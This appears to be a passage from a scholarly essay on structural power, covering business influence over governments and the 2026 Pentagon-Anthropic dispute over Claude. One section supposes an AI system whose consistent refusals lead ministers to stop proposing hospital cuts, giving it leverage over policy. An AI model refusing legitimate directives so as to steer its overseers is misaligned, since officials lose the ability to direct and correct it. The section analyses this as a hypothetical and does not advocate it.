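But the rule needs explaining too. A vote by five directors may close a factory, while the same vote by five people in a pub would not, because managers, banks and courts treat the directors' vote as the company's. The reductionist can explain the rule through what all these people accept, much as Ludwig explains a director's role, but most bankers and judges are not members of the company. So even on a reductionist view, an organization's power is not only its *members'* power. The reductionist can still make the broader claim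 that it consists of the powers and attitudes of individuals inside and outside the organization.

### Turnover, offices and the boss who decides everything

If a firm of 300 people replaces ten of its original staff every year, none of them is left after thirty years. But if the firm has kept its factory and customers, it can do roughly what it could do before, so its power cannot be the power of those particular people. A reductionist can describe that power at any time as the power of whoever works there then, and each description may be complete for its date. But over thirty years this gives a series of different descriptions of what looks like one continuing power. By List and Spiekermann's criterion, an explanation of why it continued should mention the firm. The firm still needs staff, and whether machines could fill some of the vacancies is a separate question.

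The fact that an office outlives its holders is weaker evidence than it seems that an organization has power beyond its members' power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes a country that can launch a nuclear strike only if the president, the defence minister and the chair of the general staff turn their keys simultaneously. When a president steps down, the successor gets the key, so the power comes with the office, but it does not follow that the office itself holds the power. While the presidency is vacant, nobody can launch a strike, and an empty office cannot decide to do anything. The office is a position within a structure, and it gives its occupant a power they would lack as a private citizen. If anything other than the occupant holds that power, it is the state, which created the office and can fill it again.

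The view that an organization's power is only its members' power seems most plausible for a firm whose chief executive controls everything. Such a firm has no goals but the chief's, which also makes it a poor precedent for power holders that are not human. But the chief's power still depends on other people. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather who can give orders because his henchmen recognize him as the boss. Rival gangs and the police also recognize his position, and this common knowledge helps to keep him in it. If everyone stopped treating him as the boss, he would have only the strength of one man. The same is true of a chief executive whose bank stops honouring his signature. A reductionist can explain the chief's power without mentioning the firm, but the explanation has to include everyone whose recognition helps to keep the chief in power.

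### Power held with other people's help

The godfather has what Abizadeh calls power-with, the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of others. People can exercise it through joint intentional action, as when two friends carry a sofa downstairs. They can also coordinate strategically, each choosing based on what the others will probably do, or non-strategically, when their actions fit together without anyone calculating this. Power-with and power-over can each be the basis of the other. The godfather's power over his henchmen secures their help, and their help gives him power over shopkeepers.

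Volkswagen needs other agents to carry out its decisions, but that is a weak reason to conclude that its power is not its own. A president also relies on other people to carry out orders, and we do not conclude that the presidency's power belongs to the clerks. If needing help ruled out holding power, it would rule out nearly every powerful human being too. The reductionist needs a further reason to think that Volkswagen is not an agent those people could be helping, so the dispute still depends on whether groups are agents.

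Kolodny objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all agents' power social. The formula allows for cases with no helpers or resisters, so it would cover even a hermit's ability to chop wood. Kolodny instead defines an agent's social power as the capacity to bring about an outcome with the help of partners X, thereby affecting patients Y. This definition doesn't require resistance, so in the Dresden case Y would include a worker who was glad to take a termination payment as well as those who wanted to keep the line running, since the closure affected that worker too.

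Abizadeh has since observed that even the power to lift a boulder depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it, which may depend on who owns the land. This suggests he would count more powers as social than Kolodny does. Their disagreement does not help settle whether an organization's power reduces to its members' power, because both formulas refer to an agent and neither requires that agent to be a single human being.

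### If any crowd could gang up on anyone

If people held every power they could exercise by cooperating, power would be far too easy to come by. Any three strangers on a train would have power over a fourth passenger whom they could overpower together. In *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, Dowding raises this difficulty for republicans, who count people as unfree if they are subject to domination, even when nobody interferes with them. Some coalition of others could always dominate any given person, so it seems that everybody is dominated all the time and republican freedom is impossible. Reductionists face a similar problem. If a company's power were just what its people could do by cooperating, a crowd of strangers with the same skills and equipment would already have as much.

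Pettit responds by distinguishing actual coalitions from potential ones and arguing that only actual coalitions dominate. List and Pettit add that a group must be a group agent to dominate as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a professor whose students could stop the class if they all chose to. The students do not dominate the professor, because they are just a collection of individuals. They would if they had agreed to drive the professor off campus after one more surprise quiz. Dowding replies that this makes domination depend on people's dispositions and on what they expect of one another, so looking at institutions alone is no longer enough to identify it.

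Simpson finds a deeper problem in Pettit's theory, which holds that citizens escape domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it through voting, protest and, as a last resort, revolution. By Pettit's own standards, the people as a whole are not a group agent, because outside the institutions of the state they have no procedure for settling who speaks for them or for reconciling their inconsistent attitudes. If they can still control a government, people who do not form a group agent can hold power together. Simpson calls such groups teams.

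Simpson borrows an example from Pettit in which holiday-makers form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. A reductionist might say that each of them could only link arms, and that nobody had the power to rescue the swimmer until the chain was in place. Simpson replies that if someone asks "Can we save him?" before the chain has formed, the right answer is yes. The country with three nuclear keys is an even harder case for the reductionist. The keys must turn simultaneously, so nobody is in the position of the last person in the chain, who can complete the rescue once the others have done their part.

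Simpson is right that the power to launch is not three smaller powers to launch. But saying that three people can launch together does not introduce a fourth agent. His examples refute the view that people hold all their powers individually, but not a reductionism that allows people to hold some powers jointly.

Simpson then uses teams to revive the coalition problem. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him, but none alone. If one is ready to interfere and the other two are benevolent, each benevolent master dominates the slave, who is left in peace only because neither of them joins in. Kolodny has suggested, without endorsing it, a way to test such cases, which is to ask whether the interference would happen if one agent willed it and everyone else's will stayed the same. If all three masters are benevolent, it would not happen whichever master one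 picks, so none of them dominates the slave.

This is the same question as whether a director is decisive, and it misses the same kind of power. By Kolodny's test, no holiday-maker can rescue the swimmer, and hardly any citizen can check a government. Simpson therefore adds a test of what would happen if all the members of a group willed the outcome and coordinated to bring it about. By this test, the citizens have the power to check the government, but the three benevolent masters also have the power to interfere with the slave. Simpson argues that republicans cannot accept the first result and reject the second, and that nobody is free by the republican standard because some group could always coordinate against any of us.

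Pettit could reply that three benevolent masters are only a potential danger, like a powerful organization that someone might found one day. Simpson thinks this comparison fails because teams form too easily. He adds that the slave would still be wise to flatter all three masters, and Pettit himself treats the need to keep the powerful happy as a sign of unfreedom.

The political theorist Frank Lovett has a better way to draw the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a merely possible team from a latent team, whose members have already solved their coordination problems, or are about to, for reasons specific to their situation. A typical class is only a possible team, because a student who charges the lectern cannot expect the others to follow. But if a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can count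 on the staff and the other guests to help throw him out. The diners and staff are a latent team even if they have never met, and the man's fear of them is reasonable.

Lovett's distinction makes the citizens' power depend on whether they can count on one another. People who are used to protesting together can check a government, while the same number of equally angry people may be unable to in a country where each expects to stand alone. This concedes Dowding's point about expectations, but reasonably, because expectations do affect what people can do together. The distinction also helps explain what a company has that a crowd lacks, since wages, contracts and job titles let the payroll clerk rely on an electrician the clerk has never met, and on that electrician's successor.

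## The structural power of business over governments

A company's decision about whether to build a car factory matters to a government that needs the jobs. Since the 1970s, political scientists have argued that governments' need for private investment gives business power over them even when no firm lobbies or makes a threat. If they are right, businesses have this power because they control something that states need, and such control may not be limited to humans and their organizations.

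### How the need for investment shapes policy

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms make many of the decisions that everyone's welfare depends on, such as what to produce, where to build and how many people to hire. Officials can forbid firms to do things but cannot normally order them to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. Firms need governments too. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom's general rule is that markets exist only under the protection of political authority, and that every form of political authority uses markets.

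Suppose that a government is thinking of raising a tax on profits to pay for pensions. The mechanism then has four steps:

1. The government needs private investment, because it brings jobs and tax revenue, and voters tend to turn against governments when unemployment rises.
2. Firms decide whether to invest, and they compare the return they expect with what they could earn by doing something else with the money.
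3. The tax would lower the expected return on some projects so far that firms would drop them.
4. Officials foresee this and weaken or abandon the tax before any firm has cancelled anything.

No firm has to threaten the government, or even know that the tax was under discussion. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom described unemployment as an automatic punishment for reforms that business dislikes. Nobody needs to intend the punishment, because it follows from each firm looking after its own affairs. (Whether a power that nobody acts to use can be an agent's power is disputed.)

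The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from the Marxist side in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", a 1977 essay collected in *Revising State Theory* (Block 1987). Marxists had trouble explaining why governments in capitalist countries protect capitalism when capitalists mostly do not run them. Block argued that owners look after their own profits, while politicians and senior officials, whom he called state managers, want to stay in office. State managers need a healthy economy for tax revenue and public support, so a policy that damages business confidence soon hurts them too. They therefore watch business confidence, which is investors' overall judgment of whether the economic and political climate is safe for their money.

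Block also described when this constraint loosens. In a major war, government orders keep the factories busy whatever investors think of the government. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so officials have less to lose by upsetting investors.

Neither account fits neatly into the argument from precedent. Business as a whole has no board and makes no decisions, so it is not a group agent. Small cutbacks by thousands of separate firms resemble the uncoordinated moves to the suburbs, which Lukes does not count as power. A single firm could more plausibly hold power, but most firms are too small for a government to notice what they do. The mechanism supports the claim that organizations hold power, but mainly in cases where one firm matters a great deal to one government, as Volkswagen does to Lower Saxony.

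### Lobbying and the threat behind it

Political scientists contrast this structural power with instrumental power, which business exercises through lobbying, campaign donations and hiring former officials. Lindblom and Block discuss structural power in a narrow sense, as power that comes from controlling investment. If a country banned all lobbying and political donations and enforced the ban perfectly, business would lose most of its instrumental power, but the government would still worry about investment.

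Instrumental and structural power work together in practice. When a car company's lobbyist warns a minister that a new emissions rule would close a plant, the lobbyist is using instrumental power, but the minister listens because the company can close the plant. The company knows better than the minister whether it would, so it can bluff. Structural power therefore depends on what officials believe. If they fear that a firm will leave, it can benefit even if it never meant to go, while a firm that is about to leave has little influence if they don't believe it.

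This makes structural power hard to observe. A tax that officials never propose leaves no vote or campaign for researchers to study. A government may keep taxes on business low because it fears losing investment, or because its ministers and voters like low taxes. Researchers can check whether the theory is consistent, or compare places or periods in which firms had different options.

### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

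Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, took the first approach and built a formal model of a society made up of wage earners and owners of capital. The owners divide their profits between consuming now and investing to consume more later. The government sets taxes and transfers. According to the theory of structural dependence, the government cannot shift much consumption from owners to wage earners without reducing investment.

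"Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) examines the theory that governments must protect the interests of those who own capital because the economy depends on private investment. It concludes that the theory is false in a static sense, once a policy is in place. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and shareholders is compatible with continued private investment. The right tax falls on the profits that shareholders consume and spares the profits they invest.

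A tax on uninvested profit makes a business owner poorer, but it does not make investing less attractive relative to consuming. Let *t* be the tax rate and *r* the return on investment over a year. An owner who invests one euro of profit gives up only 1 − *t* of consumption now, because the government would have taken the rest. Next year the owner can consume (1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) after tax. This is 1 + *r* times the consumption given up, whatever the tax rate.

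As a much simpler example than the model, suppose a factory costs €100 million and brings in €115 million a year later, and its owners will build it only if they expect a return of at least 10%. The table shows how much consumption the owners give up now and gain next year.

| Tax | Given up now (€m) | Gained next year (€m) | Return | Do they build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 115 | 15% | Yes |
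| 50% on the factory's profit of €15m | 100 | 107.5 | 7.5% | No |
| 50% on uninvested profits, in force in both years | 50 | 57.5 | 15% | Yes |
| 50% on uninvested profits, starting next year | 100 | 57.5 | −42.5% | No |

The ordinary profits tax in the second row has the effect Lindblom feared. The tax in the third row raises money from the owners and leaves the factory worth building. In the last row the tax is the same, but the owners learn of it a year before it starts. They can consume €100 million now untaxed, or invest it and lose half of what comes back, so they consume it.

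The last case corresponds to Przeworski and Wallerstein's second finding, which partly restores the theory. The state may be dependent on capital in a dynamic sense, because a redistributive policy that wouldn't harm investment once in force can still reduce investment while investors wait for it. Democratic governments have trouble avoiding this wait, since a party that wants to tax the rich usually campaigns on the idea and parliament then debates it for months. The danger is greatest when a reforming government is new and most vulnerable to a slump. The government could apply the tax from the day it is announced, but investors could still anticipate it from the party's manifesto.

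The static result also depends on owners being unable to invest in another country. Suppose a foreign company needs only one factory, costing €100 million, and can build it either in an untaxed country or in one whose government in effect pays half the cost and takes half the receipts. The company earns 15% on its own money in both places. But if it could have earned 10% on that money elsewhere, its extra gain is €5 million in the untaxed country and €2.5 million in the taxed one. It will choose the untaxed country, even though the tax doesn't change its rate of return.

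### What happened when firms' options changed

Dennis Quinn and Robert Shapiro studied business power in American taxation and reported in 1991 that the tax burden on business varied with the party in government. If the fear of losing investment dictated tax policy, the party in office should have made little difference. The result is compatible with a weaker constraint, under which each party chooses from a range of taxes that investors will tolerate.

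Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's "Business Power and Social Policy" (2002) gives a historical test of business's structural power. In the early twentieth century, the states mostly set American social policy, and employers could move between them. A state that made its employers pay for unemployment insurance risked losing them to a neighbour that did not. Before 1935, only Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law, although reformers had proposed such laws for years. The Social Security Act of 1935 then put a federal payroll tax on employers and let them offset up to 90% of it with what they paid into a state scheme. A state could no longer save its employers much money by refusing to set up a scheme. By the summer of 1937, every state had an unemployment insurance law.

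Employers had the same interests in 1937 as in 1930, but they no longer gained by moving to another state. Hacker and Pierson argue that this is why business lost influence over social policy in the 1930s. They also warn that employers who helped shape the new laws did not necessarily support them, since an employer who expects to lose has good reason to bargain over the details. The comparison is imperfect because the Depression had also weakened business in the way Block describes, and the Democrats had large majorities in Congress. Still, the offset was designed to deal with competition between states, and the states acted once it was in place.

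In a 2014 article, Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the British and American bank bailouts of October 2008. Both governments wanted to put public money into their large banks, including the stronger ones, so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. The American government put $125 billion into nine large institutions. Some of their chief executives did not want the money, but officials let them know that their regulators could force them to take it. In Britain, HSBC refused public capital, which spoiled the plan to include the whole industry. The government instead put £37 billion into banks that were in trouble, Royal Bank of Scotland and the merging Lloyds TSB and HBOS.

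Culpepper and Reinke conclude that American banks had less power over their government during the bailouts than HSBC had over Britain's, because the American banks' future income depended on the American market and so on American regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain and could risk annoying the British government. This contradicts the usual story that Wall Street dictated the American bailout. Culpepper and Reinke use "structural power" more broadly than Lindblom and Block do, since they count HSBC's power as structural even though it used its position deliberately and did not have to cut investment. A comparison of two countries and a handful of banks cannot establish a general law, but it does separate a bank's size from its power, because Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase were also very large and still took the bailout money.

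Business power also depends on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. He argued that managers tend to get their way on technical issues that voters ignore, but that politicians have more to gain by opposing managers once an issue becomes prominent. Managers' advantage on low-profile issues comes partly from lobbying and expertise, so the book is better evidence about business power in general than about the investment mechanism.

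Public attention can help technology companies. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that platforms such as Amazon and Uber draw power from consumers who rely on their services and may side with them against regulators. In July 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, planned to limit the number of Uber cars, the company added an app feature showing customers how long they might have to wait under the limit. The city shelved the plan. Three years later, after drivers' low earnings had become a public issue, it passed a cap. Uber had many more users by then, so the number of people who depend on a company cannot by itself explain how much power it has.

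### Governments as customers of AI developers

AI developers have the older kind of structural power when governments compete for their data centres, as they do for car plants. Governments also use AI in their own work. If a government depends on a developer's AI and would find that developer hard to replace, the developer has structural power in the broad sense, even if it invests nothing in the country.

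In July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with four AI suppliers: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But fourteen months later, its technology chief, Under Secretary Emil Michael, told reporters that one of its mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model". The model was Anthropic's Claude, which by then was part of classified systems and other contractors' products, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

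The dependence mattered when the two sides disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors and gave it three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

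The two threats are hard to reconcile because, as Lin points out, one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. The second threat also seems inconsistent with Hegseth's remark about other vendors, since a customer who can easily switch has little reason to conscript a supplier. It may have been a bluff, but it suggests that replacing Claude would have been difficult.

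Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in March. It took the Pentagon months to replace Claude. On 10 September, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into so many systems that the work took until about the start of October, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

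### What Anthropic's power amounted to

In the dispute, Anthropic could and did refuse to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it had very little power over government policy. In the investment mechanism, officials change a policy because they expect firms to hold back investment. Here, the Pentagon kept its policy and found other suppliers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 31 August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal. Michael said that soldiers who used the new ChatGPT liked it much better than Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was even roughly right, the Pentagon lost little besides time.

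Michael concluded that the Pentagon should use several models so that it would not depend as much on any single company again. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker systems or force a company to comply. Competition between American states gave employers power over social policy before 1935, whereas competition between AI developers in 2026 reduced their power over the government, because it could use another developer's models.

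The government also made refusal expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred of its business customers contacted it in alarm. In Culpepper and Reinke's comparison, HSBC could defy Britain because most of its income came from places the British government did not control. Hegseth tried to deprive Anthropic of the same protection by targeting its dealings with other companies.

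The courts will decide whether he was allowed to do so, and each side has won a case. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the designation violated the procurement statute Hegseth had relied on. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor that missions depend on keeps control over lawful military uses.

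A separate case concerns an exclusion under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April, the same court had declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Block would have predicted something close to this, since he thought that governments can act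 more freely against business in wartime.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse thinks it will probably rehear this one too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### When the dependence would be on an AI system

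Anthropic acted as a company throughout this dispute. Its executives negotiated, its chief executive announced the refusal and its lawyers sued. Claude was the product the two sides were arguing about. Hegseth accused the company, not the model, of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The company's control over Claude was also narrower than the Pentagon first suggested. Michael's memorandum supporting the designation warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgments into a model before deployment. If it did,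 the company would still hold the power but exercise it through training instead of a contract.

Some of the appeals judges had a different worry, about the AI system itself. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But unpredictability is not power. We would not say that a bridge has power over an army because the general has to plan for the chance that it collapses.

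An incident from 2025 comes closer to structural power. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which for a while refused some of its staff's prompts. According to Lin, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. This was not yet structural power, because the agency could get what it needed by going to the company and so had no reason to give up any of its plans to suit the model.

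A government's dependence on an AI system would give the system power only if each step of the investment mechanism had a counterpart. The government would have to need what the system provides and be unable to get it from another model or from its own staff. The system, rather than its developer, would have to control whether the government got it. The system lacks that control as long as the developer can retrain or replace it at an acceptable cost, because officials can then negotiate with the developer instead. The system would also have to hold back because of its own goals, since a model that merely worked badly on certain tasks would be like the bridge. Finally, officials would have to expect the system to hold back and adjust their policies in response.

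None of these conditions requires the system to be conscious, to have human members or to own anything, although a firm's control over investment rests on property rights that the state enforces. Suppose a health ministry relied on one AI system to run its hospitals, and neither the ministry nor the developer could replace it without months of disruption. If ministers stopped proposing a certain kind of cut because the system consistently refused to carry it out and they expected it to refuse again, they would be treating the system the way Lindblom thought governments treat business.

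## Power that works without anyone acting to use it

If ministers drop a hospital cut because they expect an AI system to refuse it, the system gets its way without doing anything on that occasion. The same is true of a company that pays low taxes because officials worry it might leave. Political theorists disagree about whether to call this power or luck.

### Getting what you want without trying

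The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness in "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund 2005, *Power and Luck*) and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try.

The board of five described earlier shows how luck and decisiveness add up. If the fifth member wants a proposal to pass but stays at home, the proposal still gets the three votes it needs in 5 of the 16 ways the others can vote, so the member's luck is about 0.31. If the member attends and votes yes, the proposal passes in 11 of the 16, or about 0.69. The difference is the member's decisiveness, 0.375 as before.

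Both figures depend on what the others want. If all four favour the proposal, the fifth member's luck is 1 and decisiveness is 0. The member is no less powerful, because Barry measures power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. Likewise, he argues that if American interests coincide with Mexico's more often than with Costa Rica's, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

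Dowding adopted this distinction and added that luck can be systematic. Some groups regularly get what they want without acting, because of how their society works. His main example is owners of capital in a democracy. Governments that face elections every few years cannot risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, so owners are safe from socialism whether or not they lobby against it. He reserves the term "social power" for the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately.

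Dowding also warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A group may fail because of a collective action problem that those who benefit from its failure did nothing to create. To tell whether a group is powerful or only lucky, he would look at whether it can respond when someone challenges its interests.

Owners of capital seem to pass this sensible test, since they can respond to a tax they dislike by investing less. Dowding allows that they may be powerful as well as lucky and may keep their power in reserve. Even so, his definitions divide similar cases oddly. Under them, a company that will move abroad if a tax rises uses social power when it tells officials so, because it deliberately changes their incentives. If officials have already read about its plans in a newspaper, the company gets the same tax rate by luck.

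Lukes and Haglund object that calling owners lucky does not explain why they stay lucky, or why they have got their way less in Scandinavia, with its history of social democracy, than in some other capitalist countries. Dowding could answer that the structure of society explains both, and that "luck" means only that the owners did not have to act.

Their second objection is harder to answer. People who benefit from a group's failure to organize have often made organizing harder. American employers, for example, face only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect workers who try to form a union. So the workers' own difficulty in cooperating may not be the only reason an employer has no union to deal with. In the subtitle of *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power*, Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013) raise the similar possibility that business is "trying hard to get what it wants without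 trying".

### If voters have power, so do investors

Barry disagreed with what Dowding had made of his distinction. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), he asked whether people who own or manage capital have power over governments even if nobody sees them do anything. His argument was a comparison:

1. Any account of power that gives voters power over politicians, and consumers power over producers, also gives owners of capital power over governments.
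2. Voters do have power over politicians, and consumers do have power over producers.

Therefore, owners of capital have power over governments.

Voters, investors and shoppers hold power in similar ways. Politicians avoid unpopular policies long before an election because they expect voters to punish them, just as they avoid taxes they expect to drive away investment. A single vote almost never decides an election, and a single small investor almost never causes a recession. Coffee producers have to take notice when shoppers switch brands, even though the shoppers aren't trying to govern the industry.

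Elections exist to give voters control, but investment was not designed to give investors control. This is a good reason to think that voters' power is more legitimate, but it does not show that investors have no power. Voters who turn against a government also usually want to remove it, whereas investors may only want a better return. If that difference meant that investors had no power, the coffee drinkers would have none either.

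Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defended his resource-based approach, arguing that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and are a better basis for empirical research. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, replied that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could allow that voters have it but owners of capital do not. He pointed out that Dowding accepts voters' power over governments, which Barry thought more doubtful than the power of consumers or capitalists. He called the belief that voters and consumers have power but capitalists do not an ideology that protects the privileged.

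Barry's comparison is persuasive, but if voters' power is doubtful, a sceptic could deny that voters, consumers or owners of capital have any power. This position is consistent, though anyone who takes it gives up much of the usual case for elections.

The comparison is also about whole classes of people, which are not group agents. So, like the investment mechanism, it supports the argument from precedent mainly where a government fears that one large company will leave.

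### Three tests for an agent's power

Abizadeh agrees with Barry that one can have power without acting, and he gives a fuller account of how. He starts from the idea that an agent's power is the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. A man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and is robbed, helps to cause the robbery but shows no power by doing so. An undercover police officer who displays a wallet to catch a known mugger does exercise power, because the officer wants the mugger to strike. Abizadeh turns this idea into three tests:

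- Under the welcome test, the agent must favour the outcome. To judge a past case, we ask whether the agent did favour it. To find out whether an agent has a power now, we ask whether the outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it.
- Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about by way of something the agent intentionally does.
- Under the linkage test, the fact that the agent favours the outcome must help to explain the intention behind the action.

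Under the forward-looking version of the welcome test, someone can hold power they do not want. John Stuart Mill deplored the legal power that Victorian marriage gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

Under the linkage test, unintended results can also count as exercises of power. Abizadeh imagines a film mogul who coerces women into sex, and whose colleagues become so afraid of him that they defer to his artistic judgment. He did not intend the deference, but he likes it because of the same wish to subordinate women that explains his intentions. The deference is therefore an exercise of his power, while his eventual imprisonment is not, although his actions caused both.

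In another example, a tyrant wants only to carry out his religious adviser's directives and does not care what happens to his subjects. Abizadeh thinks the tyrant still exercises immense power over them. The tyrant favours acting effectively as a ruler, and this helps to explain what he does.

Power that meets all three tests is agential power. Elicitory power has to meet only the welcome test. Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that he does not need to give orders. When a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him. He would have wanted this, but he has done nothing, so he has not exercised agential power. But his men act on what they take to be his wishes, and would act differently if he wanted something else.

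The obvious explanation is that they are afraid of him. In that case, someone might say that he only has agential power to punish them, which he is holding in reserve. Abizadeh replies that they would behave in the same way if he had lost the ability to punish them and they did not know it. He also describes godfathers whom nobody needs to fear:

- A figurehead cannot punish anyone, and his men know it. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because following one man's wishes keeps them from working at cross-purposes.
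- An old godfather cannot leave his bed, and his gang has no rivals left. His men carry out his wishes because they have done so all their lives and cannot imagine doing anything else.

Abizadeh concedes that a godfather who has already decided to punish any failure is exercising agential power, like a supervisor who steps in only when necessary. A godfather who has never thought about what he would do if his men failed him has only elicitory power. His reputation may come from past violence, but that violence was an earlier exercise of power.

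The same account covers the owner of a giant corporation who will move it wherever taxes are lowest. The government knows this and keeps taxes low. It need not have seen him move the company before, because it can tell what he will do from his position in the economy. Abizadeh calls this structural power in a strict sense, meaning elicitory power that an agent has because of its position in a social structure.

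### How to tell power from mere benefit

The welcome test limits elicitory power to cases where outcomes would change if the agent's preferences changed. Without this limit, anyone who benefited from anything would be powerful. Abizadeh's example is a water system that will run for a lifetime without maintenance. It gives people the clean water they want, but it would still deliver water if they came to prefer kombucha, so they benefit from the system without having power over what it delivers.

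This test handles the earlier cases better than asking whether anyone acted. Mexico is lucky if American policy would stay the same even if Mexico wanted something else. But the profits of capital owners might come to depend on skilled workers whose training only higher taxes can pay for. If the government would then raise taxes to keep the owners, they have power over tax policy even if they never contact an official. So Dowding is right that getting what one wants doesn't prove that one has power, but wrong to treat what comes without effort as luck.

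Abizadeh extends the idea, less convincingly. He imagines a small business owner who can't leave because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of other small owners could leave, so the government keeps taxes low for their sake. The first owner's wishes have no effect on this. Abizadeh still credits him with structural power because his interests resemble the other owners', so his preferences would change along with theirs and the tax rate would follow.

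But if the immobile owner alone came to want higher taxes, nothing would happen. His preferences match tax policy only because both depend on the other owners' circumstances. If such a match were enough for power, a courtier who always came to agree with the king's decisions might seem to have power over the king. It would be better to require that an agent's own preference helps cause the outcome, or would do so if some other cause failed. The mobile owners meet this requirement together, since each is part of what the government fears, but the immobile owner gets the tax policy he wants only by luck.

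### Where power ends and structure begins

Abizadeh limits his account to intentional agents. Some writers also attribute power to social structures themselves, which he calls "structure power". He sets this aside, though he does not consider it unimportant. The housing dispute between Hayward and Lukes is about whether people who study power can reasonably leave structure power out.

Lukes ties power to agents because he wants to know whom to hold responsible. He asks whether an agent could have made a difference by acting otherwise, so an agent can have power without doing or intending anything. An official who could fix a housing shortage has power over it even if the official has never noticed the problem.

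Comparing officials with other people under similar constraints can help show whether the officials could have acted otherwise. While Pentagon officials hesitated after Hurricane Katrina, Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff, sent supplies and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. A sheriff's position differs from a defence secretary's, but the comparison suggests that the rules constrained officials less than some of them claimed.

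Hayward thinks looking for responsible agents leaves out too much. A suburban official who keeps out apartment buildings answers to voters who already live in the suburb, not to the tenants who want to move there. The suburb also competes with its neighbours for businesses and wealthy residents. A new official would face the same pressures. Hayward therefore focuses on the rules that let each small municipality control its own land and spend its taxes on its own residents. These rules limit where poor and black Americans can live. She counts them as power, like the pattern the federal mortgage programme left behind, because people could change them.

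Her example also involves the kind of anticipation that interests Abizadeh. If a suburb's officials keep taxes low because they expect wealthy residents to leave otherwise, those residents may have elicitory power, even if none of them has ever gone to a council meeting. So some of what Lukes would attribute to structure involves power that agents hold.

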